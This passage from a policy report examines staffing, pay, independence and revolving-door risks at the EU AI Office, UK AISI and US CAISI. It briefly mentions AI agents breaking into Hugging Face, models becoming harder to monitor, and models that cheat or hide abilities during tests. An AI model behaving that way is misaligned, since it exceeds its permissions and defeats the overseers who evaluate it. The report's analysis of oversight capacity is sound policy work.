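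Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance teams needed at least 200 staff between them. In July 2026 they had 72. Touzet, an expert quoted by Tech Policy Press, argues that with such a small staff, the Office should concentrate on the few companies that build the most capable models. That is sensible, but the Omnibus has made it harder by also having the Office supervise many AI systems that companies build on their own models, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. When a national authority asks the Office to act against one of these systems, the Office has four months to say whether it will.

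The Office has grown more slowly than planned. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in autumn 2025 that the Office had more than 125 staff and intended to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. That would have brought the total to at least 160, but the Office had 145 in July 2026. In autumn 2025 it also had no head for its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's job had closed in December 2024. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* named the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate as adviser about 19 months after that deadline.

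The AI Office may get more posts. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan for 53 extra staff. By July 2026 the Commission was proposing 38, though the two figures may not count the same posts. Fortune (2026) described the 38 as an expansion already under way, which seems premature. In its latest job notice for the Office, the Commission makes recruitment depend on the 2027 budget and reserves the right to postpone or cancel the recruitment.

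### Permanent officials and contract staff

The European Commission's permanent officials win their posts through open EU-wide competitions, which can take a year or more, and usually keep them until they resign or retire. Contract agents are hired for a limited time after a simpler selection. In its notice *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the Commission seeks about 40 contract agents during 2027, including technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals.

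| | Permanent official | Contract agent under the 2026 notice |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Open competition | Applicant database, then a multiple-choice test and interview |
| Length of job | Normally open-ended | One year at first, six years at most |
| What happens when money is short | The official normally keeps the post | The Commission can postpone or drop the recruitment, or decline to renew |

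Hiring on contracts still looks slow, although it is supposed to be faster. Applicants had to express interest by 8 September 2026. The AI Office will then search its database whenever a job becomes vacant, so a successful applicant could wait roughly four to 15 months to start, whereas AISI's recruits expected to wait a week. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer in 2025 that some candidates took other jobs while the AI Office processed their applications.

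The test may not identify good evaluators either. The notice calls for the right experience, including model evaluations, interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and attacks on safeguards. But it describes only a general multiple-choice test and an interview, with no coding task or sample evaluation. As at CAISI, much therefore depends on whether the interviewers can recognise a good evaluator.

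Citizenship also limits who can be hired. Contract agents must be citizens of an EU country, whereas AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs. Transformer also reported pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought this was an unwritten political preference rather than a rule. Such a preference can still conflict with merit-based recruitment when few qualified people apply.

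Six years should be long enough to learn the work, and the American post offices improved even though their staff had much shorter careers. The first year is a bigger problem, because an evaluator who depends on yearly renewal has some reason to avoid annoying the managers who decide on it. Non-renewal is still a weaker threat than a minister's power to dismiss staff at will. The six-year limit also forces the Office to lose its most experienced contract staff unless they win another kind of post. Some people leave earlier. At least two moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025, and at least one specialist had moved the other way.

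The Omnibus's preamble calls for permanent staff, but the Commission advertised only contract jobs in this notice, published the same month. The Commission may be planning permanent posts separately, and contracts are a reasonable way to hire quickly. But 40 short contracts would not provide the permanent expertise the preamble describes.

### The scientific panel

The Act also gives the Office a panel of outside experts. The European Commission appointed 60 people for two-year terms, according to its 1 June announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They outnumber the safety unit's staff, but they are advisers with other jobs. The panel held its second regular meeting, and its first in person, on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

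The panel has stronger legal protection than the Office's own staff. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, members must be independent of every AI provider, publish a declaration of their interests and refuse instructions from anyone. The Commission selects them for their expertise but must also ensure fair representation of genders and countries. The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a possible systemic risk, so independent scientists can raise a problem that officials have missed or would rather ignore. The Office still decides whether to evaluate the model in response.

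### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Before that, the Office spent a year in what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with developers.

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, and that companies with the riskiest models received extra questions. Mätzler thinks the Office "has done its homework", which suggests that a small team can write competent questions within three weeks.

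In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents, including their number, their effects on the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes these requests and an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to ensure full enforcement of the rules, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They noted that the most demanding rules rely on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them.

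So far, the Office has publicly used its power to ask questions, which requires lawyers and a few specialists and needs fewer technical staff than its other powers. It has not yet shown that it can check the answers by testing the model. Four months is too short to call this a failure, since investigations of large companies normally take much longer.

The Act's scope also limits enforcement, and more staff would not change that. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the New York Times found that the incident was hard to pursue because the Act generally exempts tests that take place before a model's release. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises that report, which also blamed weak enforcement on shortages of staff and money.

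### A regulator inside the Commission

The AI Office is part of the European Commission. The definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64* makes it a "function" of the Commission, and any reference to the Office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission. No law gives the Office's head a fixed term or stops commissioners from overruling the Office. Article 70 requires national authorities, which mostly deal with less powerful companies, to act independently, but the Act sets no equivalent rule for the AI Office, which supervises OpenAI and Google.

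EU staff rules forbid officials to take instructions from governments, companies or anyone else outside their institution. This protects an evaluator from pressure by a national minister, but not from an order by a commissioner. The Commission has reasons to give such an order. It wants AI investment in Europe, and it negotiates with an American government that opposes international AI rules. The New York Times reported in September that the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to regulate more strictly, because of the possible economic and geopolitical consequences. When the European Commission (2024) set up the Office, it also gave it the job of promoting "innovation ecosystems", so the Office both supports the industry and enforces the rules on it.

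Four civil society groups have raised a similar concern about the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, complaining of a conflict of interest in the appointment, according to the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026). The envoy doesn't work for the AI Office, and the complaint alone doesn't establish that there was a conflict.

However, the Commission has enforced competition law through an ordinary department for decades and has fined Google billions of euros. Companies can challenge fines in the EU's Court of Justice, which discourages decisions based on politics instead of evidence. The Office must also publish its non-compliance decisions for the AI systems it supervises, naming the company and the penalty. CAISI has no such duty, and officials were able to stop its reports with an instruction.

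In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for a more independent AI Office with its own legal personality, but the final Act left this out. A separate agency could have a director with a fixed term, which is the protection best supported by research on regulators. It would help less with recruitment, because EU agencies hire under broadly the same staff rules as the Commission, with the same contract grades and preference for EU citizens. The EU's courts also limit an agency's discretion, so the commissioners might well keep the final decision on fines. Giving the safety unit a protected right to publish its test results would be a smaller change and would address the main risk more directly.

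### Ireland and Germany

The legal duty achieved little by itself, most clearly in the case of national authorities. One week before the August 2025 deadline, 13 of the 27 member states had not announced their authorities, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. By March 2026, only eight had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

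Ireland was among only six countries that had completed or substantially completed their designations by 25 April 2026, according to a useful but unofficial tracker on a small website, agentliability-eu.pages.dev (2026). Even so, Ireland did not appoint the chair and board of its national AI Office, which coordinates the work, until August 2026, a year after the deadline (The Irish Times, *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body*, 2026). The board still has to find people who can examine AI systems.

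Germany was later, and the tracker lists it neither among the six nor among the three more countries whose designations were almost final. The government chose the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, for the main role. According to the agency's website, a market surveillance authority must have "appropriate staffing" and be fully independent in sensitive areas such as policing and migration. An established regulator can move engineers and lawyers from other work, so Germany might still staff its authority faster than Ireland can build a new one.

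The two countries had the same duty and deadline, so the difference between them must come from national politics and administration. Neither case shows that the law produced qualified staff. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether it has, because under Article 70 the states' reports on staffing go to the Commission and a board of national representatives, and nobody is required to publish them. The next reports are due in August 2027.

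The Commission can take a state to court for breaking EU law, but the Omnibus responded to the delay by postponing the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Its preamble cites delays in setting up national authorities and missing technical standards as reasons. The postponement gives governments that failed to equip their authorities on time longer to do so, and it also delays companies' obligations.

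## How much does pay matter?

A law can require governments to employ AI experts, but experts can still decline the jobs if the pay is too low. AISI and CAISI compete for staff with AI companies that pay far more. The cross-country studies found no link between officials' salaries and corruption, but they don't show whether better pay attracts people with scarce skills. Experiments that randomly varied job offers are better evidence on that question.

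### What evaluators could earn

The table takes CAISI's pay from NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026). The British range covers most technical offers, according to the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an open invitation to specialists in controlling AI agents. For company pay, *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, uses data from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their pay.

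| Employer and role | Date | Annual pay | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, technical staff | Undated notice | £65,000–£145,000 | None |
| CAISI, AI research scientist | February 2026 | $121,785–$197,200 | None |
| US AI companies, median software engineer | Cited in March 2026 | Over $500,000 | Probably included |

At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, AISI's top salary is worth about $189,000, close to CAISI's. Both are less than 40% of what the median company engineer earns.

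The comparison is rough because Levels.fyi relies on what employees choose to report, and its totals normally include shares, whose value can fall. The company figure is also American, so the gap may differ in London. The best researchers can earn much more than the median. Salvador and colleagues cite a report that Meta offered packages worth up to $1.5 billion. A full comparison would also include pay at the AI Office, which uses the EU's common grades for contract staff, and at non-profits such as METR, which hire people with the same skills.

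### AISI's technical allowance

The AI Security Institute pays its technical staff a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance". According to its careers page, the allowance is part of normal pay and staff can spend it as they like.

| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total | Allowance as share of base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | 63–88% |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | 79–101% |
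| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | 70–87% |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | 68–81% |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | 94% |

At the top of Level 4, the allowance slightly more than doubles the base salary. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so the entire difference in pay between them comes from the allowance. The base salaries probably follow ordinary civil service grades. If so, the allowance lets AISI pay researchers more without promoting them.

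AISI keeps these posts outside the civil service's common pay framework for digital, data and technology jobs because, it says, they need in-depth expertise in frontier AI safety, robustness and advanced AI architectures. The argument is reasonable, since a framework for jobs that many departments share is unlikely to match market pay for people who can test frontier models.

An allowance is worth less than the same amount of base salary, because AISI's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base. For someone earning £95,000 at Level 4, the contribution is about £13,700 a year, compared with about £27,500 if the whole amount were base salary.

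The allowance may also shrink over time. The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI*, which appears to be an older advert, lists a Level 4 base of only £42,495 but the same total of £85,000–£95,000. AISI seems to have since raised the base by 11% and cut the allowance by the same amount in pounds. This slightly improves staff pensions, but inflation has reduced the value of the advertised total.

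### The American pay ceiling

The General Schedule, the main US federal pay scale, had a top salary of $195,200 in 2025. Its pay is capped at Level IV of the Executive Schedule, the scale for the government's most senior officials (Copeland 2008, *The Executive Schedule IV Pay Cap on General Schedule Compensation*). The limit therefore depends on what the government pays those officials, regardless of what machine learning researchers can earn elsewhere. CAISI's December 2025 job advert, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, offered up to the full $195,200, and two months later the maximum was 1% higher.

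Agencies can add bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% if OPM approves, but another rule limits total pay to $250,600. An employee at the 2025 salary ceiling could receive at most $55,400 extra, or 28%, even with OPM approval.

The government can exceed these limits for some people. OPM can grant "critical position pay" above $250,600, according to Salvador and colleagues. IFP notes that NIST can pay senior scientific and technical staff more than the General Schedule allows, through special senior posts or jobs outside the competitive service. IFP thinks CAISI will need to do this for senior researchers and team leads. Salvador and colleagues want Congress to let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts on special terms, as the Pentagon already can with other experts. So CAISI's advertised maximum is partly a choice, at least for its most senior staff.

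Recruits who join the government can lose money on their shares as well as on salary. Federal ethics rules can require them to sell most of their shares in technology companies, and people who leave a company usually lose any shares they were promised but haven't yet received. For an early employee of a successful company, those losses could easily exceed several years of federal pay.

NIST's use of fast-track hiring for the research scientist job is weak evidence that CAISI pays too little, because OPM has authorised fast-track hiring for technical AI jobs across the government until 2028.

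### Higher wages in Mexico

In 2011, the Mexican government recruited 350 community development agents to work in some of its poorest and most violent municipalities. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, used this recruitment to test the effect of pay. The government advertised the job in 106 places, offering 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) in 65 randomly chosen places and 3,750 pesos in the other 41. Because the choice was random, any systematic difference between the two groups of applicants should come from pay.

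The higher wage attracted more capable applicants. They scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an intelligence test, had earned about 22% more in their previous jobs, and were more conscientious and emotionally stable. The higher wage also roughly doubled the number of applicants who had earned more than 5,500 pesos, who would have to take a pay cut even at 5,000 pesos.

Higher pay did not seem to attract people who cared less about public service. Applicants at the higher wage scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on a questionnaire about public service motivation and were slightly more cooperative in a hypothetical game about sharing money. However, they were about 10 percentage points less likely to report having done charity work in the past year.

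The government then made offers to randomly chosen candidates who had passed a minimum score. At the lower wage, 42.9% took the job, and the higher wage raised this to 58%. Most of the gain came because recruiters could still reach more of the higher-wage candidates three or four weeks after the exam, and few of those they reached declined at either wage. This suggests better pay makes candidates more willing to wait, which would help the AI Office, whose applicants could wait months.

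The effects on applications and acceptances multiply. Places with the higher wage had 26% more applicants, and candidates there were 35% more likely to take the job:

1.26 × 1.35 ≈ 1.70

A 33% rise in pay therefore produced about 70% more potential recruits, or a little over 2% more for each 1% of extra pay. The figure is uncertain because the rise in applicant numbers was not statistically significant. Dal Bó and colleagues expect the effect to shrink if other employers raise their wages in response, and AI companies could easily afford to do so.

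Higher pay also made up for unattractive postings. Each extra 10 kilometres between a candidate's home and the job reduced the acceptance rate by 2.7 percentage points at the lower wage, but distance had almost no effect at the higher wage.

The 2% figure is not a reliable estimate for AI evaluators. Only 14% of the Mexican applicants had a job when they applied, and even the lower wage exceeded what about 65% of local workers earned. The experiment shows what happens when a government that already pays fairly well pays more. A 33% raise would bring CAISI's top salary to about $262,000, still about half of what the median company engineer earns. The study also did not test whether the abler applicants did the job better, as J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* notes.

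### Career prospects in Zambia

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) measured performance. In 2010, Zambia created a new civil service job for health workers who visit rural households. The recruitment posters emphasised the chance to become a nurse or doctor in half of the 48 districts, and helping the community in the other half. The job was the same in both, and neither poster mentioned pay.

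All recruits then trained together for a year and learned about the same career opportunities. They all had the same reasons to work hard after that, so any later difference in their work should come from who had applied.

The career posters attracted applicants who were more talented on average but less motivated to help others, as officials had feared. The most talented applicants, however, were equally motivated in both groups. Ashraf and colleagues explain that very able people have good alternatives, so those who apply for a modest public job usually care about the work.

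The selection panels mostly chose the most talented applicants. Recruits from the districts with career posters made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings as the other recruits. The share of young children who were underweight fell by 25% in the areas they served. The two groups were equally likely to stay in the job.

This result depended on the hiring process. If the panels had chosen applicants at random, the career posters would have brought in more able but less committed staff. Better rewards and merit recruitment therefore seem to work best together, because rewards attract a wider range of applicants and selection picks those who are both able and committed.

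However, Ashraf and colleagues cite a study by Deserranno in which the prospect of higher earnings made people who wanted to help others less likely to apply for a charity job that combined health work with sales. The effect may depend on whether the reward makes the job look like public service or like business. The Zambian experiment tested career prospects, so it can't show how much salary a government needs to offer.

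### When US financial regulators could pay more

Financial regulation resembles AI oversight because the companies want to hire the same people as the agencies that supervise them. Congress let several US financial regulators set their own pay to help them recruit and keep staff and to stop them competing with one another for them, according to *Financial Regulators* (2007), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. Bank regulators gained this freedom during a banking crisis in the 1980s, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, gained it in the early 2000s.

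The SEC's *Pay Parity Implementation* describes the agency's trouble keeping and recruiting staff before pay parity. In 2000, 13.8% of its permanent staff and 17.5% of its lawyers left, compared with 6.8% of staff across the federal government. Bank regulators paid up to 40% more for similar work. In autumn 2001, the SEC interviewed almost 500 law students and considered about a third of them highly attractive candidates. Around half of those candidates declined a second interview, and most of those who received offers turned them down.

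Smaller pay rises had helped for a while. In 1992, the SEC began paying experienced lawyers and accountants about 10% more, which reduced turnover. But these employees couldn't also receive the regional pay rises that other federal staff got from 1994, so their advantage gradually disappeared. AISI's allowance could lose its value in a similar way if the advertised totals stay the same.

The SEC got new special pay rates in March 2001, and turnover fell to 8.5% that year. The SEC partly credited the rates, but the end of the dot-com boom must also have made private jobs harder to find. The document is also the SEC's case for paying its own staff more, so its explanations deserve some caution, though the turnover figures are harder to dispute.

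Evidence on what followed is mixed, because the SEC introduced performance pay at about the same time as it gained control of its salaries. In *Escaping Pay-for-Performance*, Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz (2025) used the records of about 30,000 employees to study nine financial agencies that, between 1981 and 2006, replaced nearly automatic pay rises with performance-based ones. They compared these agencies with others that hadn't yet made the change.

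Performance pay reforms increased voluntary departures from government by 43–57%, but staff subject to them also produced 75% more regulatory documents. Those who left after the reforms had starting salaries 53–69% higher than those of comparable people who left the other agencies. Chen and colleagues argue that the reforms made staff work harder and made their ability more visible to private employers. The reforms also made government pay less predictable, which removed one reason to stay.

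Chen and colleagues estimated the effect of linking pay to performance, not the effect of higher salaries, which may have helped keep regulators. Their study is mainly a warning about how to spend extra money. Departures were concentrated in agencies where staff thought evaluations lacked transparency, and among people with few comparable colleagues, whose work was harder to judge fairly. Both problems seem likely in a team of 20 AI evaluators with different specialities, so a higher fixed salary would probably be safer than a large annual bonus.

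### Why people accept less

Some people join anyway. AISI offers them direct access to the prime minister's office, time for research without pressure to make a product, and opportunities to publish. It also gets early access to several companies' models, whereas a researcher at one company normally sees only that company's unreleased models. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes CAISI as "a startup within government" with an outsized impact.

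Many people are interested in technical work in government. In its first month, the US Tech Force, a programme that places technologists in federal agencies for one or two years, received more than 35,000 expressions of interest for about 1,000 places. But expressing interest takes little effort, and the total doesn't show how many of these people could test a frontier model.

Career prospects also help explain the pay gap. A researcher may accept two years of lower pay at AISI to learn and build a reputation before moving to a better-paid job. Such moves can create conflicts of interest, but if researchers couldn't make them, the institutes would probably have to pay more from the start.

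Political interference weakens these attractions to different degrees. CAISI's evaluators have been unable to publish since June, which makes their work less useful to the public and harder to show to a future employer. The effect on influence is less clear. Reuters reported that three senior CAISI officials planned to move to the White House, where they might have more say over policy, but a junior evaluator would gain little influence. The interruption in September showed that AISI can't promise applicants early access to models either.

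Committed staff may tolerate a lot. Chen and colleagues found that regulators who took large pay cuts to join were more likely than others to stay after the reforms. But those reforms changed how agencies paid people, not the agencies' purpose. Someone who gave up a company salary to warn the public about dangerous models has a stronger reason to leave when officials forbid publication.

Higher wages made remote postings acceptable in Mexico, so extra money might persuade some evaluators to stay despite interference. But CAISI has little room to offer it under the normal rules. The largest possible bonus, $55,400, is less than a fifth of the gap between the 2025 pay ceiling and a company salary of $500,000.

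### Where more pay stops helping

Governments don't need to match AI companies' pay. The SEC accepted that it could never pay as much as law firms. It distinguished staff who left for very large private salaries from those who left because another regulator paid more for nearly identical work, and it could realistically keep only the second group. A sensible first target for AISI and CAISI is therefore the pay at non-profit evaluators and other public bodies that offer similar work. Someone who prefers public service has little reason to stay at an agency when another public body pays more for the same kind of job.

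Beyond that, extra pay helps only if low pay is keeping good candidates away. It doesn't remove an EU citizenship requirement or shorten a British security check, and it may attract the wrong people if the selection process is poor. None of the experiments tested salaries between $200,000 and $500,000, so we don't know when further rises stop improving recruitment.

Higher salaries also mean fewer staff when the budget is fixed. CAISI's regular funding would pay for at most 28 technical employees at the 2025 pay ceiling, but only 22 at $250,600 each if overheads rose in proportion to salaries. The smaller team would be better if the raise attracted people who notice when a model cheats or hides an ability, but worse if CAISI already had such people but too few to test every important model. CAISI could reduce this trade-off by raising pay only for the few senior posts that are hardest to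 fill.

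## Does hiring from AI companies weaken oversight?

People learn many of the skills governments need to test frontier models by working at the companies that build them, so UK AISI recruited from those companies. It says its early leaders included Jade Leung, who had run OpenAI's governance team, and Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, who between them had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Many evaluators may also leave for AI companies, which pay far more. Testers may be reluctant to report dangerous abilities if a government hires freely from AI companies, but they may miss those abilities if it refuses to hire from them at all.

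The revolving door is the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it oversees. Critics fear that it leads to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve those firms instead of the public. Staff could favor a firm because they hope to work there, because they used to work there and still feel loyal or own shares, or because they share its assumptions.

### Three routes to capture

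An evaluator who hopes to join a company could protect it without lying, by stopping the tests early. In the invented example of 50 intrusion tasks, the same model solved four or 31 of them depending on how hard the testers tried.

People hired from AI companies can still have friends at their old company, and often shares in it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over safety concerns, told Axios that he had left before any of his shares vested and so no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". A government evaluator who kept shares in a former employer would have a financial interest in every result. This can also make an evaluator too harsh on a rival company, since a bad report on the rival helps the old employer.

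Shared assumptions are harder to detect. An honest evaluator with no shares and no plans to leave may still have picked up a company's views on which risks are worth testing and how much evidence of safety is enough. ProMarket describes a similar risk at the SEC, whose lawyers deal constantly with companies' defence lawyers, who are hostile to lawsuits by groups of shareholders, but rarely meet the lawyers who bring those suits. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) describes the research on departing SEC staff as inconclusive and proposes a different risk of capture. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), this risk comes from the heads of the SEC's divisions, who may expose the agency to cultural biases.

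### Strict lawyers and lenient patent examiners

The best evidence on how the prospect of a later industry job affects regulators comes from other fields, and it is mixed. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 SEC trial lawyers on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them later left for private law firms. If these lawyers had been trying to please future employers, their cases should have ended more leniently. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings ran alongside the case, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

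Lawyers who left for law firms had won larger damages than their colleagues, with no clear difference in how often their cases involved criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The toughest were those who joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined firms near the middle of the range for this specialisation, those who joined firms at the 75th percentile had won 28% higher damages. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to involve charges against the chief executive.

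The likely explanation is that such firms want people who know how to build a strong case, so being strict is a good way to get hired. Another possible explanation is that the best lawyers win more cases and receive more job offers. deHaan and colleagues argue that it matters little for policy which explanation is right, because either way the SEC got tough enforcement from people who later left.

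There were some signs of favouritism, though. Among lawyers who went to specialist firms, enforcement was weaker on some measures if they worked in Washington, where senior SEC officials are based, or joined a firm with many former SEC staff. Connections may count for more than skill in those jobs. A smaller set of 195 lawyer–case pairs showed no systematic difference between lawyers who had come from private firms and the rest. The main weakness is that the data begin when the SEC files charges, so a lawyer who quietly dropped a case against a friendly firm would not appear in them.

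Patent examiners behaved differently. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) examined just over a million US patent applications from 2001 to 2015. Law firms file most applications on inventors' behalf, and many examiners later join such firms. The patent office assigns applications almost at random among the examiners in each specialist unit, so examiners probably weren't choosing easy cases from firms they liked. Tabakovic and Wollmann could also compare how the same examiner treated different firms.

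Patent examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. They were also 6.2–11% more generous to other firms in the same postcode as their future employer, where they might also have hoped to work. The favoured patents seem to have been worse, since later patents cited them 21–27% less often. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners, which is hard to explain if examiners just admired certain firms' work. As Tabakovic and Wollmann point out, this doesn't require an explicit deal, since a tacit understanding would produce the same pattern.

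### Why the results differ

The studies' findings differ partly because they made different comparisons. The SEC study mainly compared lawyers with one another, so it could miss favouritism by a lawyer who was tough in general but soft on one firm. The patent study could detect that kind of favouritism.

The jobs also reward different behaviour. Winning a large SEC case demonstrates skill publicly, whereas rejecting a patent application impresses hardly anyone and annoys the firm that filed it. Junior examiners also risked little by being lenient, because their supervisors' checks were mostly a "rubber stamp", according to Tabakovic and Wollmann.

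AI testing has features of both jobs. Finding a way around a model's safeguards is an excellent credential, because AI companies employ people to do that. But a tester's likely future employer is often the company being tested, there are only a few such companies, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a tester tried hard enough. Publishing their work gives evaluators a stronger incentive to be strict, because it lets them show their skill to every employer at once. CAISI's evaluators have lacked that opportunity since June. An institute could also have a second team repeat a sample of its tests, which would make deliberate leniency much riskier.

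Banking provides a third kind of evidence. For *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi collected 34,064 online CVs of people who had worked for US bank regulators. More regulators moved to the private sector when enforcement was strict, the opposite of what we would expect if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. Lucca and colleagues prefer a "regulatory schooling" explanation, in which banks pay for knowledge of the rules, which is worth most when regulators enforce them.

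This explanation is only partly reassuring, since it gives regulators a reason to favour complicated rules that make their own knowledge more valuable. An official at the AI Office who wrote an elaborate documentation requirement could later charge companies for help meeting it. The test is also indirect, because it tracks staff movements by state and year, not how individual regulators treated individual banks. Banks under pressure would need more compliance staff even if the people they hired had been lenient regulators. Lucca and colleagues call the evidence "admittedly naïve to some extent".

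### Who has moved

Most of the documented moves into AISI were by its senior staff. For moves out of government, DSIT, the science department that set up AISI, publishes its decisions on senior officials' next jobs. DSIT's head of AI engineering left on 1 December 2025 and joined Anthropic's technical staff the next day. Its deputy director for international AI policy joined Anthropic's policy division in March 2025, 18 days after leaving. A director of AI policy left in mid-2025 for Nscale, which builds data centres. The three officials' job titles don't show whether any of them worked in AISI.

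British departments publish these decisions only for senior civil servants, and most AISI researchers probably rank below that level. An evaluator could therefore test a company's model and then join that company without appearing on any public list. AISI could fill this gap by publishing how many of its staff leave for each company, without naming them.

In the United States, Burns briefly moved from Anthropic to CAISI. Dean Ball, who helped draft the administration's AI Action Plan, later joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Ball wrote policy and did not test models, and the SEC study offers little guidance on moves like his because it did not examine people who write rules.

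### Disclosure, shares, recusal and waiting periods

All three governments have general conflict-of-interest rules for their staff, but did not write them with AI testing in mind. The British entries in the table come mainly from the UK government's *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants* and *Declaration and management of outside interests in the Civil Service*. The American entries draw on CAISI's job notice and federal ethics rules, and the European entries draw on the EU's Staff Regulations for officials.

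| | UK | US | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Before appointment, on changing role and every year | Within 30 days of starting at CAISI, then every year | Before recruitment and whenever a conflict arises |
| Shares | Staff declare relevant holdings | Ethics rules can require a sale | Staff may not handle matters in which they have a financial interest |
| Former employer | Departments set their own policies | Staff normally stay out of its affairs for a year if people could reasonably doubt their impartiality | Staff may not handle matters where a personal interest impairs their independence |
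| Next employer | Rules apply for one year, or two for senior staff | Senior officials may not lobby their old agency for a year | Staff report new jobs for two years, and the institution can forbid a conflicting one |

Britain's rules on jobs after leaving the civil service would cover most AISI evaluators. Civil servants must ask permission before accepting a job if they have had official dealings with the employer in the past two years, or have seen its competitors' commercially sensitive information. Almost anyone who has tested several companies' unreleased models would meet at least one of these conditions. The department can then impose a waiting period of up to two years.

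Departments have used this power to impose only light restrictions. The official who started at Anthropic the next day had no waiting period, but could not use privileged information or, before leaving, take part in commercial discussions. The policy official had to avoid contact with the government for three months and could not lobby it for a year, but could still work on Anthropic's existing agreement with the government.

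Outside scrutiny has been weak too. Eric Pickles, who used to chair the committee that vetted senior officials' jobs, called it "dead in the water, next to useless" (Markson, 2025, *Revolving-doors shakeup*). The government abolished that committee and gave much of its work to the Civil Service Commission. In April 2026 the Commission began its first audit of how departments apply the revolving-doors rules to less senior staff (Markson, 2026, *Civil Service Commission launches review of revolving-doors rules*). That audit matters more for AISI than the rules for permanent secretaries do.

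Limits on lobbying also come too late to prevent leniency during a test. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out that a former official barred from appearing before the old agency can still advise new colleagues behind the scenes. Recusal, which means staying out of a decision because of a personal interest, is a better protection against leniency. US law already bars federal employees from working on matters that affect a company they are negotiating with for a job. AISI and the AI Office could apply the same rule strictly by requiring evaluators to report their first serious conversation about a job with a company and hand over the testing of its models to someone else the same day.

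Shareholdings are easier to deal with. AISI's first chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, had stakes in Anthropic and three other companies that fell within its work. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* records that he sold three of the four stakes and arranged to make no personal gain from the other, in Stability AI. He sold at the prices of June 2023, when he became chair, so he could not profit from later gains in the companies' value. He also agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions that involved his investments. This is a good model for senior staff, though it would be a much greater sacrifice for a researcher with most of their savings in one company than for a wealthy investor.

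Disclosure forms will not reveal shared assumptions, but an institute can reduce them by mixing former company staff with academics and security specialists, and by asking someone from outside the AI industry to challenge the choice of tests.

### What a ban would cost

Some critics want to end the revolving door between government and industry. PBS quotes Sheila Bair, a former US bank regulator, who wanted a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they had regulated. Such a ban would restrict AI evaluators more than bank examiners, because an evaluator who had tested models from every leading developer could not work for any of those developers, while an examiner could still work for thousands of other banks.

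Bank regulators already struggle to keep staff. About 88% of those who started in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later, and the best educated left soonest. Lucca and colleagues warn that restricting moves between regulators and banks could make this worse, according to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*. Even Tabakovic and Wollmann, who found the clearest evidence of favouritism, don't think their results justify a ban. A ban might deter talented people from joining the patent office, and the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder.

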